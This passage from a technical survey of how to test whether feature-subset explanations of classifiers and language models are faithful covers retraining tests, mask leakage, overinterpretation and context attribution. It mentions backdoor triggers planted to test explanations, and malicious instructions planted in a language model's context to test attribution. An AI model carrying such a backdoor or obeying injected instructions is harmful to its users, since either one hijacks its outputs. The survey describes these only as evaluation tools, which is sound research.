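- B is the accuracy when only the other pixels remain.
- C is the average accuracy while restoring the highlighted pixels, strongest first.
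- D is the average accuracy while removing them in the same order, with the other pixels already gone.

The term before the minus sign is the base score in the table. It differs by only 0.004 between the two masks, so the size penalty accounts for nearly all of the difference in their final scores. The penalty makes one percentage point of the image equivalent to one point of base score. That weighting is a choice, and a different one could change the ranking of masks that are closer in size.

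In the toy example, where accuracy is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the subset {1} has an MSI of 0.25. Keeping only feature 1 gives a "yes", but so does keeping only the other three, so A − B is 0. The subset {1, 2} scores 0.5, because features 3 and 4 alone give a "no". MSI is therefore higher for a subset that is enough for the decision and whose removal reverses it than for the smallest subset that is enough. Singh and colleagues intend the score to handle images with several valid explanations, but here both minimal sufficient subsets, {1} and {2, 3} (which scores 0), score lower than {1, 2}.

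The LAX paper also recommends choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI, and it trains its own explanation method, LAX, towards the same goals. On the noisy digits, LAX had an MSI of 0.582, and the best competing method had 0.128. On CIFAR-10, LAX had the best MSI and insertion scores, but Grad-CAM did much better on deletion (0.384 against 0.581, where lower is better).

### Retraining on masked data

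ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new one on inputs with gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it. The procedure is to remove the top k features from every training and test input, train a new classifier f′ on what is left, and measure its accuracy:

ROAR(k) = accuracy of f′ on test inputs without their top k features

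Lower accuracy is better, because removing informative features should reduce it. Each method needs five training runs for every value of k to average out random variation between runs.

Suppose that in the toy example every combination of 0s and 1s is equally likely, and that the test removes the same feature from every input. The best possible new classifier is right 100% of the time without feature 4, 87.5% without feature 2 or feature 3, and 62.5% without feature 1, which is no better than always answering "yes". ROAR therefore gives the best score to a method that ranks feature 1 first.

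If the data contained a fifth feature that always equalled feature 1, removing feature 1 would not lower the retrained classifier's accuracy. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is removed. A retrained classifier may also rely on different evidence from the classifier someone wants to explain.

The shape of the gap can also reveal the class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained model gains extra cues from the positions of missing pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object. Removing the object leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained classifier still gets every image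 right and ROAR gives the explanation the worst possible score.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The test measures the left side, the information about the class that a classifier can get from the filled image. It should measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the filled image reveals the mask, as it does when a single reserved colour fills every gap.

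To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It identified the class of CIFAR-10 images almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) makes the gaps left by removed pixels hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one, then adds a little noise. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new pixel is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all of them at once.

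Two results suggest that the leak had distorted earlier comparisons. Explanation methods should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first, but with a fixed fill the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill it rose to 0.61. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip the retraining, which reduces the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

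An explanation's ROAD score can still improve without any added information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a simple trick that works on both tests: blurring an explanation or spreading out its peaks before scoring it. This improved the average ROAD score in most of the paper's comparisons. A method can therefore gain an advantage just by producing smooth, compact regions.

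### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why these scores conflict and how to choose among them. They break each criterion into three components: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments into one number. They analyse eight criteria this way, including these five:

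| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the subset remains | The score should stay high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The subset is gone | The score should fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | Only the top features remain, at many sizes | The score should be high | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The importance scores should predict the change in output | Average squared error |
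| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size are gone | Larger summed importance should mean a larger fall | Correlation |

(ROAR falls outside this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.)

By their definition, two criteria rank explanations differently if there is at least one model, input and pair of explanations for which each criterion strictly prefers the explanation that the other ranks lower. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict in this sense, using a model with four features and a full score of 20. Removing features 1 to 4 separately lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign these importance scores, and their top two features serve as the subset:

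| Importance scores | Subset | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The first explanation predicts the effect of every single removal exactly, but its top two features score only 1 on their own. Features 2 and 3 score 7 together, the best of the three pairs, and removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of only 1. Restoring a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that work against the decision. But one example is enough to satisfy the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice.

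Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because researchers have filled in an incomplete requirement in different ways, not because they have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or measure the same quantity with different errors. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of features doesn't specify the claim being made about them. "Features 1 and 2" could mean that these features are enough for the decision, that the decision depends on them, or that they rank highest, and each reading requires a different test.

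They therefore advise deciding what the explanation is being used to claim, choosing the three components to match, and publishing the choice with reasons. The reasons can come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it, or its purpose. Calling a subset sufficient means claiming that its features are enough, so sufficiency is the natural main test, and a low comprehensiveness score wouldn't refute the claim.

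They apply this advice to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors, and reports the largest contributors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank's illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor.

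How to treat factors that act together is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving the joint factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either joint factor would remove all 4 points, and if the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open and ask whoever makes it to justify it.

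### Tests with planted evidence

Another approach is to create a case where the right answer is known. He et al. plant a backdoor in a network, so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes it output a chosen class. They save copies of the network as it learns the trigger. As the probability of the chosen class rises from copy to copy, a faithful explanation should cover more of the trigger, so they score explanations by the correlation between the two trends. In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME. The test leaves no gaps in the input, and its inputs resemble the network's training data, which included images with the trigger.

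We can only be as sure of the answer as we are that the network uses the planted pattern. He and colleagues assume that the network learns at least part of the trigger. If it learns only one corner, an explanation that marks just that corner is right but gets low coverage. A trigger is also small and fixed, so a method that finds it may still miss evidence that is spread over an image or that matters only in combination.

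Regions marked by people are a poorer substitute for known evidence because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, a classifier may rely on an object's surroundings.

Planted evidence can also show what faithfulness scores don't measure. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) added high-frequency noise to every recording of sick chickens in a dataset, giving classifiers an easy shortcut. It measured fidelity as the confidence a classifier loses when the part marked by an explanation is removed. Explanations that marked the noise scored about as well as explanations that marked real calls in clean recordings. These scores were correct, since the classifiers did rely on the noise, but they didn't measure whether the noise was a good reason to call a bird sick, which a farmer also needs to know.

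To detect such shortcuts, Madabushi and colleagues compare explanations from four classifiers, then shift each explanation randomly in time. The explanations still agree after the shift if they all point to a constant hum, but not if they point to a brief call. The method flagged 81 of 121 recordings with the planted noise and 19 of 139 without it. Because it treats every constant sound as suspect, it would also reject one that was a real symptom.

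### What to report

These results suggest five things to publish with any claim that a subset is faithful:

1. The fill-in rule, with results for at least one other fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur. Separate figures are better, because an average can hide a fill that fails to distinguish any method from chance.
2. The size of the subset. Comparisons between methods should use equal sizes, and if a threshold sets the size, the report should say how the researchers chose it.
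3. At least two tests, including one that nobody used to train the method or tune its settings. For a sufficient subset, the report should give the share of decisions that survive as well as the average score lost.
4. The same tests on random subsets of equal size. For images, it is worth adding the same mask moved to a random place, since scattered pixels do a different kind of damage from a compact region.
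5. An attack on the withheld features, with its range and number of steps. The range should be wide enough for the attack to succeed when the subset is empty.

For the subset {1} of the toy, the report would look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Size | 1 of 4 features |
| Only the subset kept, others set to 0 | Loses 4 points, still "yes" |
| Only the subset kept, others random (0 or 1) | "Yes" every time |
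| Subset removed (set to 0) | Loses 4 points, still "yes" |
| Random single feature kept, others set to 0 | Loses 6 points on average, "yes" for 1 of 4 features |
| Random single feature removed (set to 0) | Loses 2 points on average |
| Attack, each withheld feature moves by up to 1 | Fails; succeeds if the subset is empty |
| Attack, each withheld feature moves by up to 2 | Succeeds |

An auditor could conclude from this table that feature 1 is enough for a "yes" as long as the other features stay within 1 of their actual values. The fourth row shows that the other features are also enough without feature 1, so it would be worth searching for a second subset.

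## Reading subsets that look meaningless or are not unique

A subset can pass tests of faithfulness and still look like noise to a person. Carter and colleagues found that this is common in image networks in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, which introduced Batched Gradient SIS. They say a classifier overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Test accuracy doesn't expose the problem if the test images contain the same patterns as the training images. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

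### Five per cent of the pixels

From each CIFAR-10 photograph, Carter and colleagues kept the 51 or so pixels (5%) that survived longest in the SIS search and replaced the rest with the average colour. They measured how well the original networks classified these images, then trained new networks of the same design on nothing else:

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
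|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

If the search always succeeds, the accuracies in the first two columns have to be equal, because it tries to preserve whatever class the network gave the whole image, right or wrong. Their match shows that 51 pixels were nearly always enough to preserve the class. On average, the networks were even slightly more confident on those pixels than on the whole image.

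Four people tried to classify 100 such images and got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. They got 40% right when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68% right when they saw half. People who see whole images get about 94% right. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour helped a little, since blue suggests a plane, a ship or a bird.

For ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 already classified with 90% confidence, it needed an average of 9% of the photograph to stay that confident. The average ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. For a pizza, the subset was mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light it was in the sky.

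The pixels also clustered along the borders of the photographs, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. This is weaker evidence than the pizza example, because the gradient-based search also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10 and may have caused some of the clustering here.

### The same effect in text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found this in text. Their method repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the network's answer stays the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one network correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

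Across three tasks, the shortened texts averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. People's scores on the reading task fell from 81 to 32. When people chose between a shortened text and the same number of random words from the original, they picked each about half the time.

The Tesla example is less strange than it seems, because only the question was shortened. The network still had the whole paragraph, so the full subset was the paragraph plus "did", and the paragraph contains few plausible answers. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for film reviews, where the review is the only input.

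They blame overconfidence. Ordinary training never trains a network to give low confidence to an input that belongs to no class, so its confidence can stay high after the text has stopped making sense. In one case, the paragraph included where each of two football teams had practised, and the question was about the Broncos. The method removed the word "Broncos" first, and the network still gave the right answer.

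### Real signal or a side effect of the blanks

Carter and colleagues propose a different cause. They interpret the small subsets as real statistical patterns in the data, which networks learn because the patterns improve benchmark performance. Their main evidence is that the new networks in the table did well on test images that were not used to train them.

The original networks, however, never learned from anything like images that are 95% blank, so their response to such images may reveal little about how they classify whole photographs. The new networks did learn from such images, but the choice of pixels may itself have revealed the class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem for retraining tests in general. Testing on new images doesn't remove it, because the original network chose the pixels in those images too.

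The random subsets are the best evidence that small sets of pixels carry real information about the class. Random positions contain no such information, so the new networks' 50–54% accuracy must come from the pixel values. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels and 71.4% with the selected 10%, so selection added only 6.9 percentage points. The original network reached 77.2% on whole photographs.

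The strongest evidence for the rival reading comes from training new networks on subsets that a different kind of network had selected:

| Network that selected the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Carter and colleagues conclude from these results that the pixels contain a valid signal for any network. But the accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. A ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate on whole images and 94.9% accurate on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected. The second figure is about the ResNet18's own accuracy. The ResNet18's answer seems to be encoded in the selected pixels, either through their positions or because the search kept only evidence for that answer.

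The ImageNet results fit this too. The new Inception v3's top five predictions included the correct class slightly less often with selected pixels (83.7%) than with random ones (85.4%), as expected if selection discards the evidence for every class but one.

The ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but accuracy on the same subsets was only 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. This poor transfer is puzzling because new networks could learn from these subsets almost perfectly.

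Carter and colleagues attribute the low figures to the data containing many different patterns, of which each network learns some. A rival explanation is that each network responds to blanked images in its own way, and that a new network can learn one network's responses from 50,000 labelled examples. Both explanations fit the low transfer, but the second also explains why the new networks' accuracy follows the selecting network's, so I find it more convincing for images.

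Text seems to be different. Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentences to a network with a different design, and it chose the same label, out of three, 81.3% of the time. Other researchers had shown that sentences in this dataset contain cues that give away the label. Real signal in the data probably explains more here than Feng and colleagues allow.

A direct test for images would be to train a network on the positions of the selected pixels without their values. Rong and colleagues did this with masks from other explanation methods and found that the masks usually revealed the class. Carter and colleagues don't report such a test. Until someone runs it on their subsets, the claim that 5% of the pixels contain nearly all the evidence in a CIFAR-10 image remains unproven.

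The subsets are still sufficient under the fill that Carter and colleagues used. They also rightly point out that if a model relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful method has to show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. An auditor who gets a meaningless subset should therefore repeat the search with another fill and another algorithm before discarding the subset or blaming the model.

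### Ensembles, dropped pixels and training for doubt

Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. One is to average the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s was more accurate than a single one (96.1% against 95.2%) and needed larger subsets, presumably because a pattern that one network relies on no longer decides the result by itself.

The other remedy, input dropout, blanks a random 20% of the pixels during both training and use. It also made the subsets larger. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary images but rose by 5 to 6 points on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

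Size is only an indirect measure of whether a subset makes sense. People shown 30% of the pixels were right just 40% of the time, so the subsets would have to be much larger before people could make sense of them. Carter and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and they don't think any of these methods can replace better training data.

For text, Feng and colleagues continued training their networks on the shortened texts, rewarding less confident predictions. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed. The average shortened question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's scores on these questions rose from 32 to 52. In the Tesla example, the shortened question changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on?". Training on randomly shortened texts had no such effect, so the improvement depended on using the particular fragments that had produced misplaced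 confidence.

### Newer image networks

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using weights available in February 2024. Their search tool, ReX, covers blocks of the image in various combinations and divides the useful blocks into smaller ones. It uses the results to rank the pixels, then restores them in order until the network outputs its original class.

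| Family of networks | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% |

The newer and larger networks therefore need even less of the image than the older ones. These figures aren't comparable with those of Carter and colleagues, who found that 9% was enough for Inception v3 at 90% confidence. Kelly and colleagues found that it needed 24% even with no minimum confidence, so much of the difference must come from the search and the choice of photographs.

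Kelly and colleagues call the newer networks "myopic" and suspect overfitting. They also suggest that a small subset reflects how well a network copes with blanked images, which would be a strength. EVA's pretraining involved images with hidden patches. If that training explains its small subsets, their size is no reason to distrust EVA. The subsets also seem more meaningful than scattered pixels, since in earlier tests ReX's subsets almost always overlapped the object that people had outlined.

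The networks often relied on different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), and the best networks from the five families scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against each other. Inception's scores are low partly because a set covering 5.4% of an image can't score above 0.38 against one covering 23%. EVA and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size and still scored only 0.29, though randomly placed sets would score about 0.06.

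Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by 2.6% of the image. The choice of images may explain this, since Carter and colleagues included only confident decisions, and a network near its decision boundary tends to need more evidence to keep predicting the same class. Kelly and colleagues, who included all decisions, suggest using subset size as a warning sign for errors, but the effect is too small to rely on, and it was reversed in the other study.

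### Several subsets for one decision

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. In one goldfinch photograph, three different regions each met that threshold. They report an average of about two sets per image when the sets share no patches, and about five when two sets may share one patch. The first figure contradicts their own breakdown, in which 79% of images have only one such set, implying an average closer to 1.2. Both figures depend on the search, which can miss sets.

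An image has more of these sets if they may overlap freely. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) found an average of 7 to 13 per image, depending on the network. They also removed patches from these sets one at a time. In a ConvNeXt network, an average of 5,360 of the resulting smaller sets per image kept at least half of the original confidence, compared with 569 in a modern ResNet50. A minimal set from the ResNet50 is therefore closer to a list of what the decision needs, while one from ConvNeXt depends more on the researcher's choice of threshold.

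Reporting only one subset can hide a second reason that would have led to the same decision. Suppose a "yes" from the toy classifier means "refuse the loan". Feature 1 is a missed payment, and features 2 and 3 are a postcode and a first language, which together reveal the applicant's ethnicity. The bank reports {1}, which is true and easy to check. If the applicant proves the missed payment was a clerical error, the score falls from 5 to 1, and the bank still refuses the loan.

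Changing only the postcode wouldn't expose this, because the missed payment would keep the refusal in place. Listing every minimal subset would expose it, but a classifier that needs any 10 of 20 features has 184,756 of them. An auditor who suspects particular features can test those instead. One run of the toy classifier with only features 2 and 3 kept shows that they are enough for a refusal.

### Picking the convenient explanation

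Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this freedom of choice makes explanations unreliable whenever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a bank facing a complaint wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can often find one without lying, because several explanations are defensible and none is uniquely correct.

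One study of importance scores and counterfactuals for tabular data found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a German credit dataset. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even when both models had made the same decision.

Sufficient subsets are somewhat better protected against manipulation, because anyone who can run the model can refute a false one. But the bank still chooses the fill, the threshold, the search order and which subset to report. It could also train several equally accurate models and deploy the one whose subsets look most reasonable. The low transfer between two ResNet18s suggests that these models would give it many different subsets to choose from.

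Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. For sufficient subsets, this means the examiner should choose the fill and run the search, which an applicant who receives only a letter cannot do.

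### Whether subsets help people predict a model

Shitole and colleagues tested this with 60 engineering students. Each student saw ten photographs, with two partly covered versions of each, and guessed which version the network would classify more confidently. One group saw a graph showing up to three sufficient subsets and the network's confidence as patches were removed from each. The other two groups saw heat maps. The graph group averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, and the heat-map groups averaged 5.4 and 5.3. Random guessing would average 5.

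*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that students averaged 57% with no explanation and 86% with the graph. The heat maps made no significant difference.

Another group saw only the sufficient subsets, without the effects of removing patches, and did significantly worse than the group that saw the full graph. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing what happens when a subset is incomplete. The task also suited the graph unusually well, since both concerned the network's confidence in partly covered images. Students took longer with the graph than with a heat map.

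These subsets were large patches in which people can recognise a beak or a wing. The rules given to students in the earlier study of Anchors were also readable, and the students' predictions were usually right when they felt able to answer. Scattered pixels are much less promising as an aid, because people could barely tell which class such images belonged to.

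## Finding the evidence behind a language model's answer

A large language model acts as a classifier when it chooses from a fixed set of answers to a question. Its input is usually the question and a context, such as a few retrieved documents. The features here are sentences, passages or concepts (a job applicant's age, for example). Withholding a feature is simple, because deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text and needs no fill colour or mask token.

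Finding the evidence behind a language model's answer is harder than finding the evidence behind a classifier's decision, for two reasons. The model may have learned the answer in training, so it can give the same answer with all the evidence withheld. Each test also takes a full run of a model with up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and the first pass of SIS would need 4,851 runs on a context of 98 sentences.

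### Estimating what each passage contributes

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use far fewer runs. Their method estimates how much each sentence contributed to an answer the model has already given:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and record the probability p that the model gives its original answer.
2. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
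3. Repeat, then fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fit penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the penalty makes this possible because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

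Suppose the toy classifier's score is the log-odds of an answer and its four features are passages. With enough runs and a small penalty, the fitted weights would be close to 4, 3, 1 and 0. We can then use the fitted formula to predict which subsets are sufficient, checking each one with one more run.

Random removal also handles repeated evidence better than leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the answer's log-odds are 4 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at 0. In ContextCite's random selections, the other passage is missing half the time, so each gets a weight of about 2.

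With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The methods were compared on how far the answer's log-probability fell without the top-scoring sentences, and on how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. Both measures involve deleting text, as ContextCite does, so they favour it. In a more independent test, with malicious instructions planted in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

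Later methods reduce the computation further. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway, to predict the effects of deleting parts of the input. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources through long conversations with AI agents, reports needing one run of the model, compared with 64 for ContextCite.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that output a probability for each option and no text. The method adds 2–7% to the time per decision. Leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 deletions takes 68 to 88 times as long. Jevidence also matched evidence marked by people better than leave-one-out did, although it was trained to predict leave-one-out scores. But it is meant to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not that evidence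 influenced the model, so it can mark passages that support the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. Those passages help a reader check the answer, but a developer who wants to know why the model was wrong needs the passages that led to the error.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove how many runs it takes to estimate every leave-one-out effect to within an error proportional to ε. The number grows with √(ln(1/ε))/ε and, for a long prompt, doesn't depend on the prompt's length. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 215, times an unspecified constant. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. Each run also has to compute derivatives, so it takes more compute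 than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals. Their experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### When the model already knows the answer

Knowledge from training can hide a passage's contribution. In the toy example, suppose the constant is +1 instead of −3 because training has already made the model more likely to answer "yes". With no passages, the score is 1 and the probability of "yes" is 73%, so the empty subset is sufficient. Deleting passage 1 from the full context still lowers the score by 4, but the probability only drops from 99.99% to 99.3%. With the original constant, deleting the same passage lowers the probability from 99.3% to 73%, even though the passage contains the same information in both cases.

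Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared how attribution methods ranked segments of the input before and after. Each test question came with six segments, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the models had not been fine-tuned on. For ContextCite and three other methods, the two rankings had an overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

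Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since a segment that supports the answer does so regardless of what the model knows. They are right if the scores are meant to show which segments support the answer, but if the scores are meant to show what this model needed, a segment it has since memorised should score lower. The more serious problem is that a low score is ambiguous, because the segment may be irrelevant or the model may already know its content. With an added rule that turned scores into labels, the best of the four methods was right about whether a segment was familiar or new only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

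They also adapt sufficiency and necessity to models with prior knowledge. Let A be the model's accuracy on the questions:

sufficiency = (A with only the top k segments − A with no context) / (A with the full context − A with no context)

necessity = (A with the full context − A without the top k segments) / (A with the full context − A with no context)

Subtracting the accuracy without context keeps the segments from getting credit for questions the model could answer anyway. For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the top three segments chosen by a method called TracLLM had a sufficiency of 1.00 and a necessity of 0.44. Those three alone restored the full benefit of the context, but the other three alone could supply more than half of it. ContextCite's top three scored 0.78 and 0.19. These formulas measure correct answers, so they don't directly explain a wrong one.

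### Editing a passage instead of deleting it

When a passage is deleted, the model can still answer from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) instead make the passages conflict with the model's memory. They replace a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the answer now contains the false date, the model took it from the passages, and if it still contains the original date, the model answered from memory.

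Memory accounted for 1.2% of the decided cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was higher when the edit was less believable. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An early version of the test left the true value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

Citations did not show whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation. Deletion scores were barely better than chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.51 and leave-one-out 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best approach compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79 across six models. Abbas and colleagues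 point out that even this measures what the model knew, not what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them (87%). *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which reads the source of an answer from a model's internal values, reports almost the same share. So a model can have used a passage even when the empty subset is sufficient.

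Newer systems follow false passages less readily, and instructions make a large difference. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems trivia questions without passages and kept the questions each system answered correctly. They then edited one assertion in the evidence to support a specific wrong answer. When told to trust the documents over its own knowledge, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer 20% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 16% of the time. When the instructions allowed prior knowledge to override the documents, the rates fell to 8% and 6%. Under the stricter instruction, the 15 systems switched more often on average when the answer was near the end of the text (37%) than when it was in the middle (30%).

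These rates are much lower than 87%, but the tests differ. Zhou and colleagues changed a single assertion, so the surrounding text could still support the true answer, and they kept answers that matched neither value. A passage may be sufficient under one instruction but not another, so an auditor's report should state the whole prompt.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compare a model's citations with the effect of deleting each passage. They call a cited passage "used" if deleting it changes the output and a "hallucinated citation" if it doesn't. Uncited passages are likewise labelled "uncited influential" or "low influence". The deletion test takes 11 runs per question with ten passages, so they skipped it in their evaluation of 7,405 questions and showed it only on examples. In one example, a cited passage had little influence and seven uncited passages had more. This is weaker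 evidence than it seems, because the cut-off for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so about half of the passages pass it by design. The score also counts changes of wording as well as changes of answer.

### A written explanation as a bottleneck

A language model can also explain its answer in its own words. In terms of the information bottleneck, a good explanation is a short text from which a reader can still recover the answer. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) tested this in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, using the 2,590 four-option science questions of ARC Challenge in English and in a Persian translation.

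Seven models answered the questions and wrote explanations. Each then rewrote its explanation under nine length limits, from 10% to 90% shorter than the original. At the 90% limit, a 50-word explanation may have only five words. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read the question, the options and the explanation, and chose an answer. The measure of sufficiency is

sufficiency = P(correct option | question, options, explanation)

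These are the small model's results with the full explanations:

| Explanations from | English accuracy | English sufficiency | Persian accuracy | Persian sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.2% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90.7% | 87.3% | 80.2% | 76.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
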